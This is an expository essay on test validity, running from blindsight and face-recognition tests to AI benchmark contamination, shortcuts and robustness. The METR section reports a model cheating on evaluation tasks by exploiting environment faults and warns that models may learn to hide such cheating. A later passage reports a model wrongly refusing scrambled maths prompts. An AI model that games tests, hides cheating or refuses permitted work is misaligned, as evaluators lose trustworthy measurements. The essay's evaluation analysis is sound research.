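Phillips thinks patients like GY do see, but their vision is so poor and so unlike ordinary vision that they hesitate to call it seeing. Even equal performance on the two sides of the visual field would not count against this view, because people can do equally well with different experiences. A colour-blind driver may tell from a traffic light's position that it means stop, while someone who cannot see shapes may tell from its colour.

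To explain the results for still targets, Phillips adopts a suggestion that Azzopardi and Cowey themselves made in 2001. The usual calculation of sensitivity assumes that the criterion stays constant. If GY's criterion drifted from trial to trial, his yes/no answers would look less consistent and the calculation would underestimate his sensitivity. Drift would not affect the forced choice, in which he only has to pick the stronger response. GY's answers depended on his previous answers in a way that fits this account. Phillips also cites studies of healthy people that cast doubt on the √2 rule.

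Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that the drift itself needs explaining, since it affected only still targets. They suggest that people normally keep their criterion steady by saying yes when they consciously see something. On this view, GY could do this for moving targets because he was sometimes aware of movement, but his criterion drifted for still targets because he had no conscious experience of them to go by and had to keep searching for a sensible criterion. Phillips could answer that GY has more past experience of movement to draw on, but Michel and Lau consider this speculative, because nobody has shown that patients use one kind of blindsight more than the other in daily life.

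Their main evidence is an experiment by Persaud and colleagues (2011), who weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side, so he was not generally more cautious there. But his high bets there were a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Michel and Lau conclude that GY knew he was good at the task overall but could not tell from one trial to the next whether he was right.

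Another experiment seems to support them, though Phillips has a simple alternative explanation. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to say where a striped pattern had *not* appeared. On his good side he got better as the contrast increased, but on his blind side he got worse, and at high contrast he wrongly chose the pattern's actual location 62% of the time. Persaud and Cowey argued that he would have avoided that location if he had consciously seen anything there. Phillips suggests that GY may have chosen the place with the stronger signal as usual and switched to the other only when he was sure he had seen the pattern. With a very strict criterion, he would hardly ever switch.

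Healthy people also fail at such tasks when they are at least partly aware of what they should avoid. Fisk and Haase (2015), in a commentary on this method, describe an experiment in which people saw a word for 75 milliseconds and had to avoid it in their answer. They failed unusually often only when they also gave one of the higher ratings for how likely it was that a word had appeared. So GY's errors are weak evidence about whether he saw the pattern.

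Signal detection theory cannot settle the question either. Michel and Lau distinguish the criterion for answering from a second threshold that brain activity must pass before a person experiences anything. They note that cells that respond to elephants may fire now and then in someone who is reading a book, but the reader does not see a faint elephant. Either threshold could explain why a person won't say yes, and we cannot tell which one does from the answers alone. Michel and Lau cite experiments as evidence for the second threshold, but those experiments did not involve blindsight.

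Whether GY has faint experiences therefore remains open. It is clearer that he can use information about a still target better to choose between two alternatives than to say whether a target is there. The most serious challenge to this claim is that his criterion may have drifted, which would make the difference in sensitivity an artefact of the calculation. His denials alone would not have established the claim, because his criterion was so strict.

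### What makes a test of report fair?

Shanks and St John proposed two conditions in 1994, in a review of research on learning without awareness:

- **Information:** the test must ask about the information that actually produced the person's performance.
- **Sensitivity:** the test must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge.

Asking Reber's students for the rules of the grammar fails the first condition if they had relied on familiar pairs of letters instead. A yes/no question fails the second condition if the person glimpsed something faintly but answers "no" because it seemed too slight to mention.

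The second condition is hard to satisfy. Researchers call a measure of awareness *exhaustive* if it misses nothing that the person consciously perceives. As Fisk and Haase explain, without such a measure an apparently unconscious effect may come from conscious perception that the test failed to detect. A small experiment that finds no awareness doesn't establish that there was none, because it can easily miss a weak effect. Researchers can also miss awareness by asking the wrong question. Wiens imagines people who can't say whether a hidden picture shows a spider or a snake, but could tell the two apart if asked which is darker.

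However, if every sign that the brain has distinguished two stimuli counts as awareness, even a change in the skin's electrical conductance, then unconscious perception becomes impossible by definition. Wiens describes Reingold and Merikle's 1988 proposal for avoiding this problem. Researchers compare answers to a direct question about the stimulus with an indirect effect, such as a change in reaction time. If they can assume that the direct question is at least as sensitive to conscious perception as the indirect measure, a larger indirect effect must have a source other than conscious perception. Neither measure has to detect all conscious perception, but the conclusion depends on the assumption about their relative sensitivity.

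Balsdon and Clifford (2018), in *Visual processing*, asked instead whether conscious perception alone could produce the results. They flashed the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 for about 8 milliseconds and then covered them with a jumble of letters. Five practised observers, including the two researchers, had to detect a digit, say whether it was above or below 5, or say whether it was round or straight. Their sensitivity differed between the tasks, which earlier researchers might have taken as a sign of unconscious perception. But a model in which observers answered correctly if they saw the digit and otherwise guessed could explain the differences.

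Reports and performance sometimes agree, even near the limit of what people can see. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment that collected both on every trial and converted them to d′. The two measures gave similar values and were strongly correlated. In other experiments, people could tell stimuli apart before they reported seeing them, or reported an experience before they could say what it was. Researchers therefore have to check how self-reports relate to performance on each task, rather than correcting them by a fixed amount.

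### Covert recognition in a damaged network

Even a gap that remains when the tests are equally demanding need not come from two separate systems. Some researchers had explained covert recognition in people with prosopagnosia, such as PH, by supposing that their face-recognition system was intact but cut off from the rest of the brain. Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, tested whether damage to a single system could also produce covert recognition.

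Researchers trained a small artificial neural network to connect people's faces with their names and with facts such as their occupation, then removed some of the units that processed faces. The damaged network was poor at naming faces, but it still showed covert recognition in three tasks. It relearned correct names more easily than it learned wrong ones, it settled into a stable response sooner for familiar faces than for new ones, and a face still affected how quickly it sorted a name by occupation.

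The network's knowledge of each face was spread over many connections, with no separate store of unconscious knowledge. Some of these connections survived and pushed the network's activity in the right direction, too weakly to produce a name but strongly enough to make a related response faster. They also made relearning easier because they were already close to the right values. The indirect tasks could therefore detect knowledge that was too incomplete for naming, much as a patient can succeed at a comparison with only part of the information about an object.

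This result doesn't settle what is wrong with PH, because a rival model reproduces his results with the damage in a different place. In *Understanding covert recognition*, Burton, Young and colleagues (1991) altered one set of connections in a model of normal face recognition. In their account, the units that recognise faces still work but pass on too little activity for him to know who the person is. In both models, though, the same pathway produces the open and the covert responses.

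## Can a test be passed without the ability it is named after?

Doctors often use the Benton Facial Recognition Test, which Benton and Van Allen introduced in 1968, to check for prosopagnosia, the condition that kept LF and PH from recognising faces. Many people with prosopagnosia score normally on it, and so do many healthy people when they can see hardly any of the face.

### Matching faces by their hairlines

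Each of the 22 items shows a photograph of a stranger above six other photographs. In six items, one of the lower photographs shows the same stranger from the same angle. In the other sixteen, three of them show the stranger with the head turned or the light coming from a different direction. All the faces stay in view, so nobody has to remember them, and the original test has no time limit.

Each correct choice earns a point. Someone who picks at random will average one point across the six single-match items and 24 across the rest, where half the faces are correct. That is 25 out of 54. Clinicians usually treat 41 or more as normal.

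In 2004 Duchaine and Nakayama gave both forms to 11 people with *developmental prosopagnosia*, who have had trouble recognising faces all their lives without any brain injury. Nine scored in the normal range on the short form and seven on the long one.

A year earlier, Duchaine and Weidenfeld had found a likely reason by hiding the inner part of the faces, so that healthy people saw only the eyebrows and hairline. Many still got a normal score, though nobody should be able to pass a test of face recognition that way. Murray, Bennetts and colleagues (2021) note in *An Update of the Benton Facial Recognition Test* that some people with prosopagnosia say they look for such details, because a hairline doesn't change between photographs from the same session. MS did roughly the same with colours when he looked for borders.

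A person can pass a face-matching test either by seeing that two photographs show the same face or by comparing hairlines, so a normal score can't rule out prosopagnosia. A low score is still good evidence of a problem, because she fails only if she can't do either well enough.

Suppose 100 people with developmental prosopagnosia and 100 people without it take the long form. About 64 of those with prosopagnosia will pass at the rate Duchaine and Nakayama found, and suppose 95 of the others do too. Someone who passes then has a 40% chance of having prosopagnosia, not much lower than the 50% before the test, while someone who fails has an 88% chance. The estimate of 64 comes from only 11 people, so these percentages are rough, but failing is much stronger evidence of prosopagnosia than passing is of its absence.

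A low score can have other causes, though. *Neural evidence for progressive decline of visual face recognition ability* reports that 12 of 19 people with Alzheimer's disease who finished a computerised version scored below 41. The researchers had to stop the test early for 11 others, who complained that it was too hard and too long and had particular trouble remembering which faces they had already picked. The same difficulty may have lowered the scores of those who finished.

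Such explanations are much less likely for JG, a 20-year-old man described in *A neural marker of the human face identity familiarity effect*. He says he has trouble recognising his own parents, and he scored 28, only three points above chance. But his IQ is 124. In another matching task, where guessing would give 50%, he was right about 97% of the time with upright pictures of cars and 47% with upright faces.

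### Does timing the answers help?

Rossion and Michel (2018), in *Normative accuracy and response time data*, tried to improve the Benton Facial Recognition Test by computerizing and timing it. The 307 young adults they tested took three minutes on average. Someone who has to compare faces one feature at a time should take much longer, so Rossion and Michel recommend considering the time as well as the score.

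DY, a patient with prosopagnosia, scored 41, just inside the normal range, but the score alone does not show how he reached it. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* describes how he took 12 minutes and laboriously compared one feature after another, often thinking aloud.

Timing the test can't identify people who compare features quickly, and there seem to be many of them. In *Not So Fast!*, DeGutis, Li and colleagues gave the timed version to 36 people with developmental prosopagnosia and 62 without. Those with prosopagnosia scored almost six points lower on average but were not reliably slower. Among the healthy people, accuracy predicted how well they remembered new faces and recognised celebrities, while speed predicted neither. DeGutis and colleagues suggest that telling people to be quick may have made the accuracy scores more informative, because people could no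 longer take as long as they needed to get the answers right.

Murray and colleagues found that their 32 participants with prosopagnosia took 341 seconds on average, compared with 248 seconds for healthy people of similar age. But only seven were abnormally slow, and two others had abnormally low scores. The remaining 23 passed on both measures.

Changing the photographs helped more. Murray and colleagues made a new version with photographs taken on different days, often months apart, so that hair, skin and lighting varied. It identified 15 of the 32 people with prosopagnosia instead of nine, and wrongly flagged 13% of the healthy people instead of 12%.

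Fifteen people with prosopagnosia still passed both versions of the test on both measures. Some of them may have had the ability it tests, because it keeps every face in view, and someone whose only problem is remembering faces should pass it. Murray and colleagues could have recruited such people, since they chose participants who did badly on at least two of three other tests, two of which involved remembering faces or recognising famous ones.

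More tests of the same kind may not show whether a person who passes has the ability, because the same trick may work on all of them. *A novel, rapid, quantitative method for face discrimination* mentions a patient with prosopagnosia whose accuracy was normal on at least four other face tests.

### When the answers were in the training data

In AI research, a *shortcut* is a way of getting a test's answers right without the ability the test is meant to measure. An AI system may have seen the answers in training, satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, or rely on a surface cue, as people do when they match faces by their hairlines. Researchers need a different check for each.

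A benchmark is *contaminated* if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. This is hard to avoid when both are public. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 bugs that programmers reported and fixed in 12 public software projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. The model edits the code, and automated tests then check the result.

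OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as an improved selection of tasks from an older benchmark, and AI developers used it widely to report progress. In February 2026 the company advised them to stop. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that its researchers became suspicious when the company's own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks they considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a setting with a specific name that the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software. A good programmer who hadn't seen that version could have fixed the bug and still failed the tests.

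To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The questioner had each task's description, official fix and tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task, and could change its approach after each turn. Another model judged how much new information each answer contained. In the clearest cases, a further judge checked that the questioner hadn't revealed too much itself.

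All three models could reproduce parts of the official repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The Anthropic model quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. A model is very unlikely to produce such details by working out the repair itself.

A model that can't recite a repair may still have seen it. OpenAI compares this to students who see an exam in advance and do better even if they don't memorise the answers. Conversely, a model that remembers a repair might also have been able to work it out. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but its audit doesn't estimate how many points they gained this way. The audit also excluded reasoning models, so it didn't test the strongest systems.

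One alternative is to write new tasks and keep them private, which OpenAI recommends despite the cost. As long as the tasks stay private, they can't be in the training data. But a model may do worse on them because they are harder, so the difference in scores doesn't directly measure how much of the old ones it had memorized.

The audit also found that SWE-bench Verified could reject correct solutions. Experienced engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, and others checked for features that were not in the task description.

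These 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the remaining progress therefore required knowing or guessing details that the tasks didn't supply. The faulty tests also increased the advantage from contamination, because a model that remembered the official repair could pass where a correct but different repair would fail. Failing one of these tasks was weak evidence of a missing ability, unlike failing the Benton test.

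### When the scoring can be satisfied without doing the task

Even a model that has never seen a task may find a way to score points without doing it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR tries to measure a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR estimates the time horizon from how often the model completes each one.

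METR calls it cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. This definition covers only what the model does, so METR can apply it without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone. Using the same harness, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. The estimate of its time horizon depended enormously on how METR scored those attempts:

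| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is reasonable for judging whether the model did the task, but it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheats may never have tried to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success may overestimate the ability the task was meant to measure, because finding a flaw in a test may take considerable skill of a different kind.

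Leaving out the attempts would bias the estimate if the model cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't otherwise do. It also left METR without any data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models.

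Examiners check for this kind of undeserved pass by looking at what the model did in each attempt. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited written reasoning, which can make cheating easier to spot. But any cheating the examiners miss counts as an honest success, so a model that hid it better would score higher. METR worries that future models may seem better behaved only because they have learned to avoid detection. It also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in one test may not hold in another.

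Detecting that a model used a loophole doesn't show whether it could have done the task without it. Researchers can find out more by closing the loophole and running the task again. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it closes two obvious loopholes in advance by cutting off the model's internet access and deleting each project's later history, which contains the human-written fix. These steps stop a model from looking up the answer during the test, but not from reproducing one it saw in training, and they don't close loopholes that nobody has noticed.

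### When a surface cue gives the answer away

A model may also pass a test without remembering it or exploiting a loophole, because the test's makers accidentally gave the answer away. This is easiest to see in tests of how well models understand pictures. For example, a model can answer "What colour is the milk in this photograph?" with "white" without using the photograph.

*MMGist* (2026) describes how researchers tested five recent models on visual benchmarks with the pictures removed. On average, the models still answered 66.7% of the questions correctly in AI2D, a benchmark about science diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. The wording of some questions left only one plausible answer. The models could answer others from real knowledge of the subject, but their scores were no evidence that they could read the diagrams.

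Some cues show up only across many questions from the same test. In a test about pictures, for example, the answer to "how many chairs are in the room?" might nearly always be four. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a way to find such patterns before a benchmark comes out. The designers train a model on the text of some of the questions and answers, without the pictures, and test it the same way on the rest. They repeat this with different parts of the test held back. If training helps the model answer without the pictures, the text must contain a pattern it can learn.

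This training raised the model's score by 17.9 percentage points on VSI-Bench, which builds its questions from templates, and by 13.1 on CV-Bench. The model learned little on MMMU, even though another model, GPT-4o, could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures. The training check therefore finds patterns within a test but can miss questions a model can answer from general knowledge.

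Designers can then remove the questions that depend most on such patterns. Doing this with VSI-Bench lowered the score of a specially trained model answering without pictures from 44.7% to 32.0%. The gap between the scores with and without pictures was also wider than after removing the same share of questions at random. On MMMU, choosing which questions to remove by how much the training had helped was no better than choosing them at random.

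A model that can pass a test without the picture may still use the picture when it has one. The healthy people who passed the Benton test with only eyebrows and hairlines visible presumably look at the whole face when they can see it. Comparing scores with and without the picture is more informative. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model got every question right in a multiple-choice task about volume without seeing the images, when guessing would score 20%. The layout of the task was fixed, so the model didn't need to judge any volumes. On other tasks in the same study, scores fell by as much as 60 percentage points without the images, so those scores depended on them.

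Even a large fall in score without the pictures doesn't prove that the model understood them, because the cue may be in the pictures themselves. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines tests in which a model has to recognise that it can't answer a question from the picture. In one test, masking had left traces in the pictures, and the researchers could perfectly separate the answerable cases from the unanswerable ones using the pictures alone. A model that relied on those traces would do much worse without them, as would a model that understood the pictures.

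Researchers can catch this by hiding the question and keeping the picture. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, includes this check as well as the one without pictures. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) adds a check in which the model sees only the possible answers. All these checks can still miss a cue that requires both the question and the picture. Suppose that whenever a question asks which of two objects is bigger, the right answer happens to be the one on the left. A model needs the question to know that it should pick the bigger object and the picture to know which object is on the left, but it can answer correctly without comparing their sizes.

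## Does an AI system's success carry over to changed tasks and real work?

Checks for shortcuts find only the kinds that researchers thought to look for. Researchers can also change the task and see whether the system still succeeds, because a shortcut usually works only on the test it came from. If a small change lowers the score, there are few possible explanations, but a system that still succeeds may be unable to do anything very different. Success on a very different task is better evidence of a general capability, but failure is harder to interpret.

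### The same problem with new numbers

Changing the numbers in a long-division test would expose a pupil who had memorised the answers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. They turned 100 of its problems into templates and made 50 new versions from each.

In one problem, a call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. To make a template, we can replace the numbers with letters. If a call costs *p* dollars a minute for the first *n* minutes and *q* dollars a minute after that, a call of *t* minutes costs *np* + (*t* − *n*)*q*. Each letter needs a range of sensible values, and the values have to fit together (here, *t* must be greater than *n*). A computer can then fill in new values. For example,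 if the first 12 minutes cost $0.70 each and the rest cost $0.40 each, a 42-minute call costs $20.40, and a model that had only memorised "$31" would get this wrong.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems harder. In one version, the price drops again after 25 minutes, to $0.30 a minute, and the 60-minute call costs $24. The next version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces the cost to $18.

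Finally, they added clauses that don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

These are some of the 2024 results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
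|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data. Memorisation could plausibly explain a drop in scores when only names and numbers change, but GPT-4o's score stayed almost the same. Adding conditions makes a problem longer and harder, so a child who can solve the original might fail too.

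Models do make mistakes when irrelevant clauses are added, but they may be misunderstanding what the question asks. School problems rarely contain numbers that the pupil doesn't need, and some of the altered questions are awkward. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. o1-preview left the donated items out of its calculation, and some people might do the same.

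Even the drop with new numbers is less certain than it appears in the table, because the 5,000 new problems come from only 100 templates. A model that can't handle percentages may fail all 50 versions of a percentage problem, but those failures are evidence of a single weakness. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) accounted for this when retesting 20 of the 25 models, and found a statistically significant change in only eight.

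The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and this difference accounted for half of the remaining cases. The researchers then changed the worked examples in the prompt, for instance to make the model write a short program instead of a solution in words. Five of the eight models no longer showed a significant change in any of the four new formats.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to rule out arithmetic slips by keeping the numbers in a similar range. They acknowledge that their results would not be significant under different statistical assumptions. The retest did not cover extra conditions or irrelevant clauses, which caused much larger drops in accuracy.

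### Do newer models still stumble?

The scores in the table are now mainly of historical interest. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested newer models on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They disguised the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems together or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. For nearly all the disguises, the prompt included instructions for recovering the original.

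Average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% for Nemotron-7B, a small model whose parameters anyone can download. A model that could solve a problem can still lose points here because it can't recover the text. Gemini got 99% of one year's problems right when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The problems were identical, so the difference must come from reading the columns.

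Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, almost as much as Nemotron-7B's, but for a different reason. It refused to answer most prompts with rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to trick the model. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that Claude could not do the mathematics.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 altered versions of the 100 problems from *GSM-Symbolic*, in most cases at several levels of severity. The four models tested were not among the newest, but the stronger ones performed well despite paraphrases, typing errors and layout changes.

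All four models lost more than a fifth of their usual accuracy when the prompt contained instructions that conflicted with the task, such as an order to ignore part of the task. Users often want a model to obey the latest instruction, so the drop is better evidence about which instructions a model follows than about whether it can do the calculations.

The models were also bad at questions with an impossible premise, such as how many eggs are left in a box that holds minus six. They usually calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem, although they reliably noticed when a question left out essential information. Their failure on impossible premises is a more serious limitation, since a person who understood the situation would not need a special warning.

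Typing errors can still make recent models much less accurate. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an average drop of 14.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4 when it reasoned at length before answering. The researchers attribute the drop to how models split text into pieces, since a misspelled word becomes an unfamiliar series of pieces.

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% on questions about what a program does when it runs. On altered questions, the researchers recorded a change of −19.52 on their measure of robustness. The drop was smaller in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), where eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, averaged 88.7% on the original scientific tasks and 83.2% on the altered ones.

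The best models could still solve the competition problems when they were disguised, so their success is not just memory of particular wordings. How far that success carries over still depends on the kind of change. A model that handles scrambled sentences well may do worse with misspelled ones.

### Rules for a language nobody speaks

An altered problem still looks much like problems in the training data. A stricter test requires the same ability in a task where patterns learned from that data don't help, or even lead to the wrong answer.

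Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to build such tasks in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. In 2021 Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which people often take to mean that the models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. A model that could only do this should fail when an instruction calls for text that goes against those patterns.

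The researchers therefore invented languages and gave the models the rules without any sample text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, running Qwen with and without a written chain of reasoning. Each system attempted each task 50 times.

In one group of tasks, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. Some prompts then asked for an ordinary English story, while others presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. A model that merely echoed its prompt would use the pairs about equally often in both. The pairs made up a median of 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's English stories and 57% in its new-language stories. Llama, the only model without extra training to follow instructions, hardly used them in either.

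Another rule required the models to pair every verb with an irrelevant second verb marked with the ending "-qw". Verbs that appear close together in English usually have related meanings. When the prompt stressed that the second verb should have nothing to do with the first, all the models chose second verbs that were less similar to the first.

The hardest tasks required translating between two invented systems. In the first, "-qw" marked the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. To translate a past-tense verb from the first system into the second, the model had to replace "-qw" with "-jx", because keeping "-qw" would move the event into the future. About a dozen other rules applied at the same time.

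In a still harder version, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. The researchers compared each answer with the correct one on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Qwen's median score was 0.65 when it reasoned first, GPT-4o's was 0.06, and OLMo's and Llama's were 0. Qwen occasionally produced exactly the right answer.

Zimmerman and colleagues argue that familiar word patterns can't explain such successes, because those patterns favour different answers, so the models must have formed some abstract representation of what the instructions meant. Memorisation is also unlikely, because when the researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the tasks, they found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. They don't claim that the models understand language as people do, or that the models can reason.

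The exact translations are the best evidence for this view, since it is hard to see how a simpler process would produce them. The stories are weaker evidence because a model only has to treat "write in this language" differently from "write in English" to pass, although even that is more than echoing. The view the study refutes is also extreme. A model may represent the meaning of an instruction and still fail to carry it out most of the time.

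Failures on these tasks are hard to interpret. Zimmerman and colleagues note that a model may not have understood the rules, or may have understood them but been unable to produce such strange text. The models had done well on popular benchmarks, and the researchers suspect that some of those benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. But the translations may be harder than the benchmarks, since few people could apply 15 unfamiliar rules at once without pencil and paper.

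### Clinical tests of vision

Some tests that doctors already use on people can serve as new tasks for AI models. In a study reported in 2025, researchers gave 51 vision tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can all process images. Of these tests, 29 came from sets that clinicians and researchers use to examine patients, and the rest came from experimental psychology. Most of the images could not have been in the training data, because the researchers scanned them from test booklets that were not available online or generated them for the study.

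Clinicians consider a patient impaired on a test if they score more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy people. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude were each impaired on 18 of 50 tests and Gemini on 16. The three models had very similar strengths and weaknesses.

They were slightly better than people at recognising objects, for instance from outlines or silhouettes. They were much worse at comparing the lengths of lines or the sizes of circles, and at tasks where one shape partly covered another. In two tests with hidden shapes, all three did worse than chance.

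The models could identify what a drawing showed but had trouble with its lines. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in semantic dementia, where Rogers and colleagues' patients had more trouble with colour categories than with shades.

Success at naming objects was poor evidence that these models could see simple properties of a picture. A healthy person who can name a drawing of a teapot can almost always tell a long line from a short one, so a doctor who has tested the first ability can assume the second. The models' results show that this assumption can fail when a test designed for people is given to a machine.

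A low score does not show which part of a model caused it, however. The researchers mention a study of other models in which the part that processes images recorded simple visual properties well enough, but the part that produces text didn't use them well. Similarly, DF's hand responded to the width of a block even though she could not report that width.

The clinical standard can also make a small gap look serious. On a test that nearly every healthy person passes without a mistake, the standard deviation is tiny, so a few errors count as impairment. This effect can't explain scores below chance. The models date from 2024, so their results are not evidence about how well current models see.

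### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Researchers can also test whether a system can use what it has learned for another purpose. Planets are a good subject for this because there are two quite different ways to predict where they will go.

Johannes Kepler described a planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained the path by a force that pulls the planet and the sun together:

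F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. Someone can predict where Mars will be next month from the ellipse alone, but with the law they can also calculate the pull on Mars at any point and apply the same formula to a moon or a falling apple.

Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a neural network to predict orbits and then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They fine-tuned it on a few examples in which the correct output was the force on a planet at each point of its path. Many different rules fit so few examples, so the network's answers elsewhere depend on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to generalise from examples in one way rather than another. If the network had organised what it learned about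 orbits around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict forces correctly.

The network predicted the orbits very accurately but got the forces wrong. The researchers then used *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The formula it found for the network's predicted forces made no physical sense.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, notes that forces did not appear in the network's internal representations even after training on as many as 20 billion pieces of data. So more data of the same kind is not an obvious fix, but the follow-up describes the reason for the failure as unclear.

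One possible reason is that the original task never required the force, since any method that gave the right next position would succeed. The network may also have had some useful knowledge of forces in a form that this kind of fine-tuning could not bring out. The test is therefore better evidence of what the network could readily reuse than of everything it contained.

The network can still predict orbits, which may be enough for an astronomer who needs only positions. But on this evidence, it would be wrong to claim that the network had learned how gravity works. The result also does not apply directly to language models trained on physics textbooks, because those textbooks state Newton's law in words, whereas this network had to infer it from the paths alone.

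### Games without instructions

In the orbit study, the researchers knew exactly what data the network had been trained on. That is rarely possible with the leading language models, so the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designs tasks that should be unfamiliar to all of them. In March 2026 it launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. A player has to try out actions, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on efficiency as well as success, so a player who needs many more actions than people do gets fewer points.

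People can solve all the games, but the best model at launch scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

The foundation obtained this last score with its Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. On the same day it published a second score for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%, from a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Such features control which parts of a model's earlier work remain available to it when the record grows too long. Both tests used the same model, so the extra 37 points came from the harness.

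Which score better reflects the model's capability depends partly on what the games are supposed to test. As Millière and Rathkopf's discussion suggested, we can blame a failure on an obstacle only if the obstacle is independent of the ability being tested. If the games test whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, a poor record of earlier moves is such an obstacle, and the better harness removes it. But if they test whether a model can learn from experience, keeping track of what it has found out is part of the ability, and the better harness does some of that tracking for the model.

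Both scores are useful. Someone comparing models from different developers needs the first, because a difference in the second may come from the software around the models. The second matters more to a company that plans to run GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's own software, because the company will be using the whole system.

OpenAI's harness alone doesn't explain the rise since March, because the score on the Standard harness also rose sharply. But by September the format had been public for six months, so developers had had time to prepare for games of this type, even if their models had never seen the particular games in the test. The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached general, human-level intelligence.

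### Research and medical advice

Games and puzzles have clear rules for success, but a lot of real work does not. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work, using the questions behind two AI research papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the answers or looked them up.

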